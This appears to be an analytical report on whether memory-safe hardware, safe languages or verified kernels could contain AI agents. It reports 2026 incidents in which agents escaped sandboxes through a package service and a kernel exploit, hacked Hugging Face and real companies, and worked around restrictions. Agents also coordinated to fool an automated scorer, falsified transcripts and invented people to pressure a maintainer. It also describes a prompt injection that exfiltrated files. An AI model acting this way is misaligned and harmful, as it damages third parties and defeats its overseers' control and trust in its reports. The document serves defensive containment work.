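Most of these tests had a person direct a model at a target. An agent that tries to escape from its own sandbox is in a different position, which changes how much some of the results matter:

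| Result | For an outside attacker | For an agent that runs code in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview could not exploit Linux over a network | A real obstacle | Little comfort, because the agent already runs code on the machine |
| It exploited Linux as a local user | Useful only after a first break-in | Directly relevant, unless the sandbox blocks access to the flawed code |
| Calif's exploit survived MIE | Useful only after a first break-in | Relevant on a Mac, though a strict sandbox might block some of the system calls |
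| Failed attempts cause crashes | The attacker can move on to another victim | The operator can stop every copy of the agent |
| Users install patches late | Many old devices to choose from | Only the operator's hosts matter, and the operator can update them |

The agent starts closer to the kernel, but its operator has more control than a phone owner, who will probably just reopen a messaging app that crashes. The operator can halt its agents after a crash, and can refuse to run them on any machine that lacks the latest fixes.

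An outside attacker who rents a model also has to get past filters against misuse, or use a model without them. The ExploitGym tests ran with the companies' filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, it produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. A company that tests or trains its own model may have switched the filters off, so its sandbox has to contain the model without them.

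The tests also measured what models can do when asked for an exploit, but an agent with a different task may never attempt one. OpenAI placed bait in a simulated version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra is the better attacker, but it never took the bait.

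An operator also knows which model it has to contain, so it can have that model attack the sandbox before giving the model any work. A browser maker can't do this for every model that attackers might use. The test is less reliable if the operator runs it with a different model. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview failed on 29 of the 120 flaws that GPT-5.5 exploited, so a sandbox that had withstood Mythos Preview could still have fallen to GPT-5.5.

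## Would memory-safe hardware have prevented the AI containment failures of 2026?

Memory-safe hardware would not have prevented most of these failures. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, each reported agents acting on systems they were not meant to access. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, looked at several such cases and found that most of the agents had used network access that somebody had given them, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox.

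| Case | Cause its owner reported | Memory-safety error | Control that could have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation that reached Hugging Face, July | Unknown flaws in a service for installing software, then exposed credentials and flaws at Hugging Face | One at Hugging Face, not needed for the main route; not disclosed for one step inside OpenAI | No shared service with a path to the internet; stopping the test at the first alerts |
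| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | A published Linux kernel flaw | Yes, an out-of-bounds write | Installing the fix |
| Anthropic's outside evaluations, reported in July | A misunderstanding left internet access open | None known | Checking the network before each test |
| AISI's evaluation, July | Deliberate internet access, with no live monitoring | None known | Limits on destinations; live monitoring |
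| Anthropic's October report on real websites | Models worked around restrictions | None known | No live internet access; limits on actions at each site |
| Files leaving Claude Cowork | Hidden instructions, and an approved address that accepted uploads to other accounts | None known | Checking whose account a request uses |

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research-only model on ExploitGym, the set of 898 real vulnerabilities. The agents had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran internally to fetch and store packages. Artifactory could contact the outside world on the agents' behalf, so it was part of the trusted computing base for isolating them from the internet.

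Agents had been exploiting it for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first successful attack to 26 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory in late June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Artifactory stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

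Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and the agents reasoned that it might hold material about their tests. They got in by using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and gained full control of at least one machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

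The flaws that OpenAI describes in Artifactory are logic flaws. The service made requests, issued credentials or ran code when it should have refused, and bounds checks don't prevent that. At Hugging Face, an agent did use a memory-safety error to get a server to return a small amount of neighbouring heap memory, and CHERI would probably have stopped that read. But agents had already obtained Hugging Face credentials by another method earlier that day, and they ran their commands through a separate flaw that didn't involve memory errors.

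OpenAI does not say how two agents separately gained full control inside the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. A kernel memory error or a badly configured container could have allowed it. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the second agent afterwards, and it got out through Artifactory. Other agents had reached a public web page the day before, so controlling the virtual machine probably wasn't essential to the escape.

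### The kernel flaw of 19 July

Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents working inside one of Artifactory's containers broke out through the Linux kernel. They noticed that the kernel version had a recently published flaw, adapted a public exploit to take over the host, and then moved into connected systems. OpenAI says this breakout played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The kernel exploit is the only confirmed instance in these cases of memory corruption defeating a barrier.

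UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, but memory tagging and CHERI might still not have caught it. According to *CVE-2026-53362 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the write runs past the end of a network packet's data and into a record stored directly after it. Linux keeps both in one allocation, so neither tagging nor CHERI's usual bounds would necessarily have stopped the first bad write.

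Apple called this kind of overflow extremely rare when it explained what its own defences leave out. The hardware could still have caught a later step of the attack, and a CHERI kernel would have caught the first step if its developers had set narrower bounds for packet data. Only a test would show whether the hardware would have stopped the attack.

A software update would have been enough. NVD published the flaw and its fix on 4 July, 15 days before the agents exploited it, but OpenAI had not updated this machine.

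### Cases with no barrier to break

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, which builds cybersecurity evaluations. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. Claude had been told it was offline, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

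CoSAI reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that stole credentials, and 15 systems ran it within an hour. Anthropic says the models did not need to "hack out" of anything, so even a flawless processor would have carried out the same commands.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise inside virtual machines. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

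Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. That can't fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because they also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The kernel and processor handle a request to a public website as ordinary traffic, whether or not the agent should have sent it.

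CoSAI treats authority as a separate question from containment. Its example is a consumer's AI assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym booking. Stronger isolation would not have prevented this, because the assistant was allowed to use the gym's booking system, and the system never checked whose booking it was cancelling.

The weakness in Claude Cowork also involved a permitted channel. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account. The files went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work, so the network filter let them through. Anthropic mentions no victims. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. It then added a filter inside the virtual machine that rejects requests carrying somebody else's key.

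### Which components failed

Anthropic points out that in Cowork, the network filter it had written itself failed, while the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp did not. The company says gVisor and seccomp held because they had faced well-resourced attackers for years before AI agents existed. Three vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in Claude Code fit the same pattern. All three were in Anthropic's own startup code, which processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project.

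A component may also survive an incident because nobody attacked it. OpenAI's agents took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company. Modal says its isolation between customers was not compromised, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether the agents tried to break it.

| Component | Outcome | Did an agent attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory at OpenAI | Failed several times | Yes |
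| Linux kernel beneath Artifactory | Failed on 19 July | Yes |
| Sandbox inside OpenAI's virtual machine | Agents gained control of the virtual machine | Yes, by a method OpenAI has not disclosed |
| OpenAI's limits on outgoing traffic | Blocked a direct attempt; agents went around them through Artifactory | Yes |
| Cowork's network filter | Allowed files out | Yes, following an attacker's instructions |
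| Hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp in Anthropic's products | Held | Not disclosed |
| Modal's isolation | Held | Not disclosed |
| AISI's virtual machines | Held | No |

Every component in the table that agents are known to have attacked either failed or could be bypassed. The components that held are better designed for the job, which may be why they held, but these cases provide little evidence of that.

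OpenAI's experience also complicates Anthropic's lesson. Artifactory was an established commercial product, and the Linux kernel is standard software, though this copy lacked a fix. Standard parts also have to be configured correctly. CoSAI cites a test in which models found a gap in the system-call filter of a hardened sandbox. Its builders had made a mistake that Linux's documentation had warned about for a decade.

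### Two readings of the incidents

On one reading, configuration, credentials and network access are weaker points than hardware and should be fixed first. Nearly everything in the first table supports this. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds another example, a leaky outbound path in an OpenAI sandbox. The security company Check Point reported it privately, and OpenAI fixed it in February 2026. Operators can fix such weaknesses on the machines they already have.

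The other reading is that agents took the easiest route and will turn to the layers below once it is closed. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux containers, takes the incident as evidence that kernel vulnerabilities prevent containers from isolating what runs inside them.

Agents do look for other ways to complete a task when the intended way is blocked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that AISI found GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. In OpenAI's evaluation, the agents used Artifactory as a message board to trade requests and techniques. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

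The two readings conflict less than they seem to. If an agent takes the cheapest way out, the strength of its containment is the smallest of the costs of all the routes:

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs one hour to find an open network connection, ten to find a flaw in a shared service and fifty to find a kernel flaw. Perfecting the kernel first leaves C, the time needed to find the easiest route, at one hour. Closing the network connection raises C to ten hours, and then fixing the service raises it to fifty. After that, only a stronger kernel or processor helps. An incident shows which route was quickest in one environment, but not how long the next one would have taken.

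Events at OpenAI in July show some of this movement. After engineers blocked the known routes through Artifactory, agents found new ones within two days, so the attacks shifted within the same service before they moved to lower layers. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment, restricted outgoing traffic and required virtual machines for high-risk code, so containment now depends more on the hypervisor and the kernels. Agents in that environment could also exploit memory errors when they had to. On 19 July, about an hour and a half after the kernel escape, one of them solved its assigned task with a memory-corruption exploit.

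I think the first reading is right for an operator whose agents still share a service that can reach the internet, and that such an operator can adopt better processors later. OpenAI's agents may no longer share such a service.

### What a few self-reported cases can settle

These cases show that agents can do serious harm without any memory error and that they can escape a container by exploiting one, but not how common either is. If memory corruption caused half of all containment failures, four cases picked at random would all lack it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These cases also weren't picked at random. Mythos 5 appears in both the Irregular and AISI tests, and three of the cases come from cybersecurity evaluations run without the usual safeguards.

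These are also only the cases that somebody noticed. AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs, according to CoSAI, and the affected organisations had noticed nothing. An agent that took over a kernel could alter that machine's logs, so the failures most relevant to memory-safe hardware may be the hardest to find.

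OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

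METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but the disagreement matters when the transcripts are the main evidence. METR's findings are also limited because it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

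METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, and its investigation excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The evidence for the kernel escape of 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

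## Is this hardware in the machines that run AI agents?

An operator that relies on virtual machines, as OpenAI now does for high-risk code, would have trouble buying memory-safe hardware to run them on. Apple's newest phones and laptops use memory tagging in the kernel, but few servers support it, and nobody appears to sell a CHERI processor for data centres.

A feature in the chip does nothing by itself. The firmware and operating system have to turn it on. For containment, the kernel or hypervisor also has to use it on its own memory. This is the position in early December 2026:

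| Machine | In the chip | Used by ordinary programs | Used by the kernel or hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17, Macs with an M5 | Pointer authentication, tagging | Both in Apple's own software; other apps must opt in to tagging | Both |
| Google Pixel 8 to 11 | Pointer authentication, tagging | Tagging for a few processes, in an optional mode | Tagging only with GrapheneOS |
| AmpereOne servers | Pointer authentication, tagging | Both, if the firmware allows tagging | Pointer authentication; no known use of tagging |
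| Most other Arm cloud servers | Pointer authentication | Yes | Yes, if the kernel's builder leaves it on |
| x86 servers | Shadow stacks | Yes | On Windows, but not on Linux |
| GPUs and AI accelerators | None known in products | – | – |
| CHERIoT microcontrollers | CHERI | Yes | Yes |

### Phones and laptops

Laptops are relevant because agents such as Claude Code run their commands on the user's own computer. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement is always on in devices with an A19 or M5 processor or later, and it covers the kernel. Macs with an M2 processor or later have a separate Apple protection for the page tables.

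The GrapheneOS project, which develops a security-focused version of Android, writes in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that third-party apps on Apple's systems get tagging only if they opt in. It adds that Apple's documentation warns of performance and stability problems. On an M5 Mac, then, the kernel beneath a coding agent has tagging, but the agent's harness has it only if its developer opted in. Not all new Macs have the hardware. A user on the GrapheneOS forum complains that the MacBook Neo, Apple's entry-level laptop, has the older A18 chip.

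Android phones have had tagging for longer but use it less. The Pixel 8 introduced it in October 2023, but Google has never turned it on by default. Since Android 16, Advanced Protection Mode, which is optional, turns it on for a few processes. GrapheneOS, which is based on Android, uses it by default for the entire kernel and nearly every core process and app. Android runs on Linux, so GrapheneOS has shown that a Linux kernel can work with tagging throughout, which is encouraging for servers.

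Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether a device has memory tagging. When the Pixel 11 came out in August 2026, GrapheneOS's developers concluded that its hardware almost certainly lacked tagging and advised people not to buy it. Within days they found signs of the hardware in a test version of Google's software, according to *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (Keverenge, 2026). Google's December update added the missing firmware support, according to *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026). GrapheneOS also says that Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 has tagging, so Android phones with the feature are no longer limited to those with Google's own chips.

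### Arm servers

Pointer authentication is common in Arm servers because Arm added it in version 8.3 of its architecture, and current server chips follow later versions. The Linux kernel documentation covers pointer authentication and tagging on 64-bit Arm. Linux can also sign the kernel's own return addresses.

Memory tagging is much rarer. Kaushik and colleagues describe AmpereOne, launched in 2024, as the first data-centre processor with tagging. A compatibility list, *Hardware support for the Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, marks the feature as missing from Amazon's Graviton 4, Microsoft's Cobalt 100, Google's Axion and Alibaba's Yitian 710. The list carries a warning that it may be inaccurate, and it seems to date from around mid-2025, so newer chips could differ.

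Cloud companies have a financial reason to leave tagging out. Kaushik and colleagues cite Meta's figure that memory makes up 35% of the cost of a server platform. Reserving 3% of that memory for tags, as Arm's reference design does, therefore wastes about 1% of the platform's cost. The reserve can't be smaller, because nobody can predict which parts of memory a program will tag.

AmpereOne stores the tags in error-correction bits, which avoids that loss but slightly weakens error correction. With the stronger of its two schemes, the chip still detects every fault it did before, but it can no longer correct about one in 5,000 faults of one kind.

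Servers would also benefit more than phones. More than 90% of the virtual machine types in Microsoft's Azure cloud have a single core, so well over a hundred customers could depend on a single hypervisor on a 192-core processor. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that cloud servers need synchronous checking. But no large cloud company appears to have said that it runs a hypervisor with tagging turned on.

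A rented server may not offer memory tagging even if its processor supports it. *AmpereOne M / A4 on Oracle Cloud*, a post on Ampere's community forum, describes a whole server rented from Oracle with a chip from the AmpereOne M line, which Kaushik and colleagues had used for their tests. Its Linux kernel supported tagging and there was no hypervisor to block it, but the processor reported that tagging was unavailable. The user who rented the server suspects that Oracle's firmware leaves tagging off, and mentions a Supermicro server on which the owner can turn it on. This is one user's finding, although a virtual machine from the same Oracle range gave the same result. An operator who wants tagging should probably test for it before signing a contract.

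### x86 servers

Intel and AMD processors have no pointer authentication. Intel's shadow stacks have shipped since 2020, first in PCs and later in servers. Mhassni reports that Windows supports them in its kernel as well as in ordinary programs. The Linux kernel, including KVM, still runs without them, though it can use the companion feature, indirect branch tracking.

Memory tagging for x86 is still a plan. Intel and AMD announced it in October 2025 under the name ChkTag, and Intel now calls it Memory Tagging Technology. AMD lists it among the technical milestones of the industry group the two companies lead. In July 2026 Mhassni still described it as upcoming and expected the full specification later in the year. No full specification seems to be public yet, and neither company appears to have named a processor that will have tagging. New processors usually take years to design, so x86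 servers with tagging are unlikely to help contain agents soon.

Evangelista says in *ChkTag*, Intel's announcement, that the technology should suit kernels, hypervisors and startup firmware as well as applications. Tags will be in virtual memory that the system can often allocate as needed, so a server may not have to reserve space for all of them in advance. Software will also choose which memory accesses to check. This lets developers keep the slowdown small, but an attacker could exploit an error in any access they leave unchecked.

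Intel has started preparing Linux for the feature, with patches in March 2026. The level of protection x86 tagging gives will depend on details that are not public, including tag length.

### GPUs and other accelerators

An agent's model usually runs on GPUs or other accelerators, while its tools run on ordinary processors, often in a different building. A memory-safe GPU would not help keep those tools in their sandbox.

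A GPU becomes part of the problem when the agent's own code can use it, as in machine-learning research:

1. The agent's program asks the GPU's driver to move some data. The driver normally runs in the host's kernel.
2. The driver gives the GPU the addresses of the data in main memory.
3. The GPU reads or writes that memory itself, which is called direct memory access.
4. The IOMMU checks whether the GPU may use those pages.

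The driver, the GPU's firmware, the IOMMU and its tables are therefore all in the trusted computing base. If the driver writes outside a buffer, that is an ordinary kernel memory error, which tagging or CHERI in the main processor could catch. If the driver gives the GPU a wrong address, those checks may not apply. In AmpereOne, only the processor cores compare tags. The connections between the cores and the memory controller carry the tags without checking them, so a device that writes straight to memory presumably bypasses the tag check.

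The IOMMU still limits the damage, although it did not stop the GPUBreach attack. An operator can also assign a GPU to a single virtual machine and run the driver inside it. An agent that exploits a flaw in the driver then gains control of only that virtual machine, though the firmware and the IOMMU stay in the trusted computing base. A simpler precaution is to keep the agent's tools off the servers that hold the model's weights, so that its code can't call their GPU drivers.

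Accelerator makers don't appear to offer anything comparable to tagging or CHERI. Intel (2026) promotes TDX Connect, a confidential computing feature, for sensitive AI work. It protects a customer's virtual machine and the devices attached to it from the host, whereas containment has to protect the host from the virtual machine. The CHERI Research Centre, founded at Cambridge in 2025, lists accelerators among its research topics.

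### CHERI from Morello to microcontrollers

Morello is still the closest thing to a CHERI server chip. Arm developed it in about a year with UK government support and released it in 2022, according to *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025), a report on a talk by Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip. The short schedule forced some compromises. Arm gave Morello machines to companies and universities to evaluate but never made the chip a commercial product. The CHERI Research Centre runs its website on a Morello machine, with the web server nginx divided into compartments.

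The most powerful commercial design is Codasip's X730, which uses the open RISC-V instruction set. *CHERI Insights* (Malenko, 2026), a presentation for the industry group CHERI Alliance, describes it as a mid-range 64-bit application processor. In November 2025 the X730 was running on reprogrammable chips, according to *Recent updates on CHERI and the CHERI Research Centre (CRC)* (Watson, 2025). Such chips are useful for developing software but much slower than a manufactured processor.

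Codasip is also adapting Linux, which matters more for agents than CheriBSD because so many cloud servers run it. In August 2025 its team got a Linux 6.16 kernel working in which every pointer is a capability. The earlier version for Morello had kept ordinary pointers for most of the kernel. Shaw said the team was concentrating on the basics. The kernel did not yet pass all of a standard set of tests, and work on compartments had only begun. A conference organiser asked whether dividing the Linux kernel into compartments made sense, since it wasn't designed for that. Shaw thought it was possible "at least to some extent".

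CHERI is furthest along in microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and industrial equipment. CHERIoT, a 32-bit version for these devices, is available on a development board called Sonata. Microsoft published a post about its own CHERIoT core, CHERIoT-Ibex, in May 2026. These processors are far too small to run an agent's tools. They could still help indirectly, because servers contain small processors that start and manage the machine, and the firmware on those processors is part of the trusted computing base.

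A standard would let several companies make compatible chips. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, is working on a CHERI extension called Y. In November 2025 Watson called it close to ratification, and in February 2026 Malenko expected it to be ratified soon, but the CHERI Research Centre still listed it as current work in mid-2026.

The European standards body ETSI is working to fill a different gap, the lack of an agreed definition of memory safety. Its group first met in September 2025 and aimed to have a draft largely complete by the end of March 2026. The group is writing definitions and levels of assurance that should let a buyer require memory safety in a contract without naming a technology. That work was also still under way in mid-2026.

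### What adoption costs

The published figures suggest that the hardware itself adds little to costs, while changing kernels to use it takes much more work:

| | Memory tagging on AmpereOne | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7.6% lower on a fully loaded standard test set | Less than 5% lower on Codasip's X730 |
| Memory | None, compared with 3% for a reserved area | Less than 1% for validity tags, plus larger pointers |
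| Processor area | No figure | Less than 5% more |
| Software | A setting for the heap; recompiling for the stack | Recompiling everything, with some changes by hand |

Much of the slowdown on AmpereOne comes from software. In the worst case, a compiler test completed 30% less work with tagging on. Kaushik and colleagues traced the largest slowdowns partly to the standard C library, which uses a slower method to request memory from the kernel when a program uses tagging. In the compiler test, it made about 28,000 of these requests, compared with 94 without tagging. A better library could reduce the slowdown on existing chips.

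The figures for CHERI come from people who sell or promote it, and don't appear to include revocation, which slows programs further. Shaw had no measurements yet of how much more memory programs use in total.

Protecting a program's stack with tags requires recompiling the program. Arm says it also requires a trustworthy stack pointer, and recommends combining stack tagging with pointer authentication and restrictions on indirect jumps.

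CHERI requires more changes, especially in low-level code. The KDE desktop needed changes to 0.02% of its lines. Malenko gives 0.1% to 0.5% for nginx and 1% to 2% for FreeBSD, which is at least 50 times the share for KDE. Linux is hard to convert partly because its developers often store pointers in an ordinary integer type, which has no room for a capability. An agent's operator needs to protect the kernel more than any other program, and it is one of the hardest to convert.

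### Barriers to adoption

Ollie Whitehouse is chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which supports CHERI. In a talk at a CHERI conference in March 2026, he listed seven barriers to adoption (Whitehouse 2026, *CHERI*): the null hypothesis, incentives, transparency in technology, availability, the cost of parts, test coverage, and the availability and quality of tools. The null hypothesis is presumably the default view that CHERI isn't worth the trouble until somebody shows otherwise. He wanted supporters to measure CHERI's benefits, show that no better strategy exists at scale, and keep reducing the cost of adoption.

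The most obvious barrier for someone who runs agents is that they can't buy a CHERI server. Poor test coverage is a less obvious one. CHERI turns hidden memory errors into crashes, and if a company hasn't tested its software thoroughly, some of those crashes will first happen while customers are using it.

Watson, who directs the CHERI Research Centre, says that adoption is now a problem of incentives and no longer one of technology. Customers rarely ask for resistance to attacks, so companies invest in features that customers do want. He has often heard that increasing overheads such as memory traffic by 2% to 5% would use too much energy across the world's data centres, but he doubts this. His view that technology is no longer the problem seems right for many applications but premature for kernels, because CheriBSD's kernel cannot yet revoke pointers to freed memory and CHERI Linux is even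 less mature.

Governments are trying to change the incentives. Mhassni notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts hardware that prevents memory-safety flaws as an alternative to memory-safe languages. Malenko points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for a product's security throughout its life and applies in full from December 2027. The Act may have less effect on cloud companies that design their own servers, since they don't sell those servers. Watson's goal is for some form of strong memory safety to be universal within 30 years.

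## Could safe languages, verified kernels or separate machines do the job instead?

Operators who can't buy servers with CHERI or memory tagging can still reduce their exposure to memory errors by running software written in a safe language, using a kernel or hypervisor that has been proved correct, giving the agent less code to attack, or putting the agent on its own machine. Some of these options are easier to get than memory-safe hardware. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) already rents servers on which a mathematically verified component keeps virtual machines apart.

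### Rust and its unsafe sections

Rust prevents most memory errors by refusing to compile programs that might contain them. Every piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the data through a reference, but the compiler rejects the program unless it can prove that no reference outlives the data. If a reference can change the data, no other code may use the data while that reference is in use.

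A Rust compiler would reject the earlier use-after-free program, which freed the name's memory and then wrote through the old pointer. A name's length isn't known until the program runs, so Rust checks it then. In the overlong-name example, that check would stop the program before the 65-byte copy changed the permission. Both protections are deterministic and work on any processor. They also separate two fields of the same record, which memory tagging does not.

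Some code can't follow these rules. A driver controls a device by writing to particular addresses, and the compiler can't determine what is there. A virtual machine monitor, the program that gives a virtual machine its virtual disks and network cards, has to access that machine's memory at addresses the machine supplies. Rust lets programmers mark such code as unsafe and use pointers that the compiler doesn't check. A mistake there can corrupt memory belonging to safe code elsewhere in the program.

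Mythos Preview found a mistake like this in a monitor used in production. The flaw let a malicious virtual machine write out of bounds in the memory of the monitor's process on the host. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the monitor because the flaw had no fix yet. An attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model did not produce a working exploit.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a security notice from the same day, reports an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which is written in Rust, according to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*. AWS thanks Anthropic for finding the flaw. It may be the one that Carlini and colleagues described, but the notice doesn't connect the two. An attacker would need full control inside the virtual machine to exploit it, and could run code on the host only under further conditions. AWS has fixed the flaw, which affected none of its own services.

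Hardware checks add the most to Rust in these unsafe sections. CHERI enforces a pointer's bounds even in code marked unsafe, so it could stop such a write if the monitor's capabilities were narrow enough.

Safe languages don't prevent logic flaws. Docker starts its containers with runc, which is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw its models found in runc that could let a container image write to the host's file system.

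The main drawback of a safe language is having to rewrite old code. Google avoided most of that work in Android by using Rust for new code, but this helps less with a kernel already written mostly in C. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if code quality has improved since that rule was introduced, he expects thousands of faults in each system.

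### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4, which Gernot Heiser helped create, is a kernel small enough to prove correct. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code because it is a microkernel, which controls memory, processor time and communication between programs but leaves file systems, networking and most drivers to ordinary processes.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several connected proofs. The central one establishes that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. On some processors, another proof extends this to the machine code, so an error in the compiler can't undo the result. In terms of possible behaviours:

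machine code ⊆ C code ⊆ specification

The developers proved that the specification doesn't let a program change another program's data without authorisation, so the machine code can't allow it either. They also proved secrecy and availability properties of the specification.

The proofs also rule out buffer overflows and similar errors in the kernel. For the code they cover, this is better than CHERI, which only turns an overflow into a crash. According to the foundation, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the developers completed the main proof in 2009.

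People have found errors in the parts without proofs, including the versions for multiple cores and for virtual machines on x64 processors. A cloud server would probably need at least one of these versions. Heiser says that verification currently covers only a single core and that work on a multicore design is in progress.

Even the verified versions rest on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of startup code that the proofs assume are correct. The proofs also assume that devices that access memory directly won't overwrite the kernel, and the secrecy proof doesn't cover timing. The hardware must also work correctly, and Heiser writes that the guarantees no longer hold if Rowhammer or a faulty chip makes it misbehave.

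An operator could run an agent's Linux system in a virtual machine on seL4. Each virtual machine would have its own monitor, running as an ordinary process that seL4 confines. A flaw like the one in Firecracker would then endanger only the virtual machine that exploited it.

Building such a system is hard. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because developers have to supply nearly everything above the kernel, and few people have the expertise. Drones and some electric cars use seL4. Newer systems such as LionsOS provide many of the missing parts, but mainly for embedded devices.

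Proving a larger kernel correct would be much harder. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser says effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream kernels are about a thousand times larger. If their specifications grew in proportion, a proof would take a million times as much work, or 11 million person-years. Splitting a kernel with a specification of size *n* into *k* equal and independent parts would in theory divide the effort by *k*, from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k. With a thousand parts, the proof would still take 11,000 person-years.

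### What CHERI-seL4 adds

seL4 separates programs from one another but doesn't prevent memory errors inside a program, as the CHERI Alliance points out. A malicious image could therefore still reach access tokens held in the same process. CHERI-seL4 adds CHERI's checks within each process.

According to the University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4*, programs that run directly on the kernel get bounds checks, but not yet compartments or protection against use after free. Virtual machines can use all of CHERI's features if their operating systems support them. In a demonstration on Morello, CheriBSD and a CHERI version of Linux ran side by side in separate virtual machines.

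The version of seL4 with CHERI support is still experimental, and nobody has verified it. seL4's proofs apply only to exact versions of the code, and *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, warns that even a seemingly trivial change can void them. For now, an operator has to choose between the verified kernel and the one with CHERI support.

### A verified component in commercial use

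AWS announced its Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) reports that the engine became available with the new Graviton5 processors, which AWS is promoting for AI agents.

AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine is a small layer of Rust code beneath the company's hypervisor. It controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor can't access customers' data directly and has to go through the engine. An agent that exploited a memory error elsewhere in the hypervisor would therefore still have to get past the engine to read another customer's memory.

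Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, up from 260,000 when AWS announced the engine. For the operations covered so far, they prove that:

- the code follows its specification and has no memory errors
- a virtual machine's private data stays hidden except where the specification permits disclosure
- operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private data

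The proofs for Nitro cover part of one component, so Saidi is generous in calling it the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The proofs include the main operations for creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but not yet the management of PCI devices or of the virtual interrupt controller. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

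Even so, this is a considerable advance for anyone who rents servers. AWS now offers the engine on three families of server.

### Cheaper proofs

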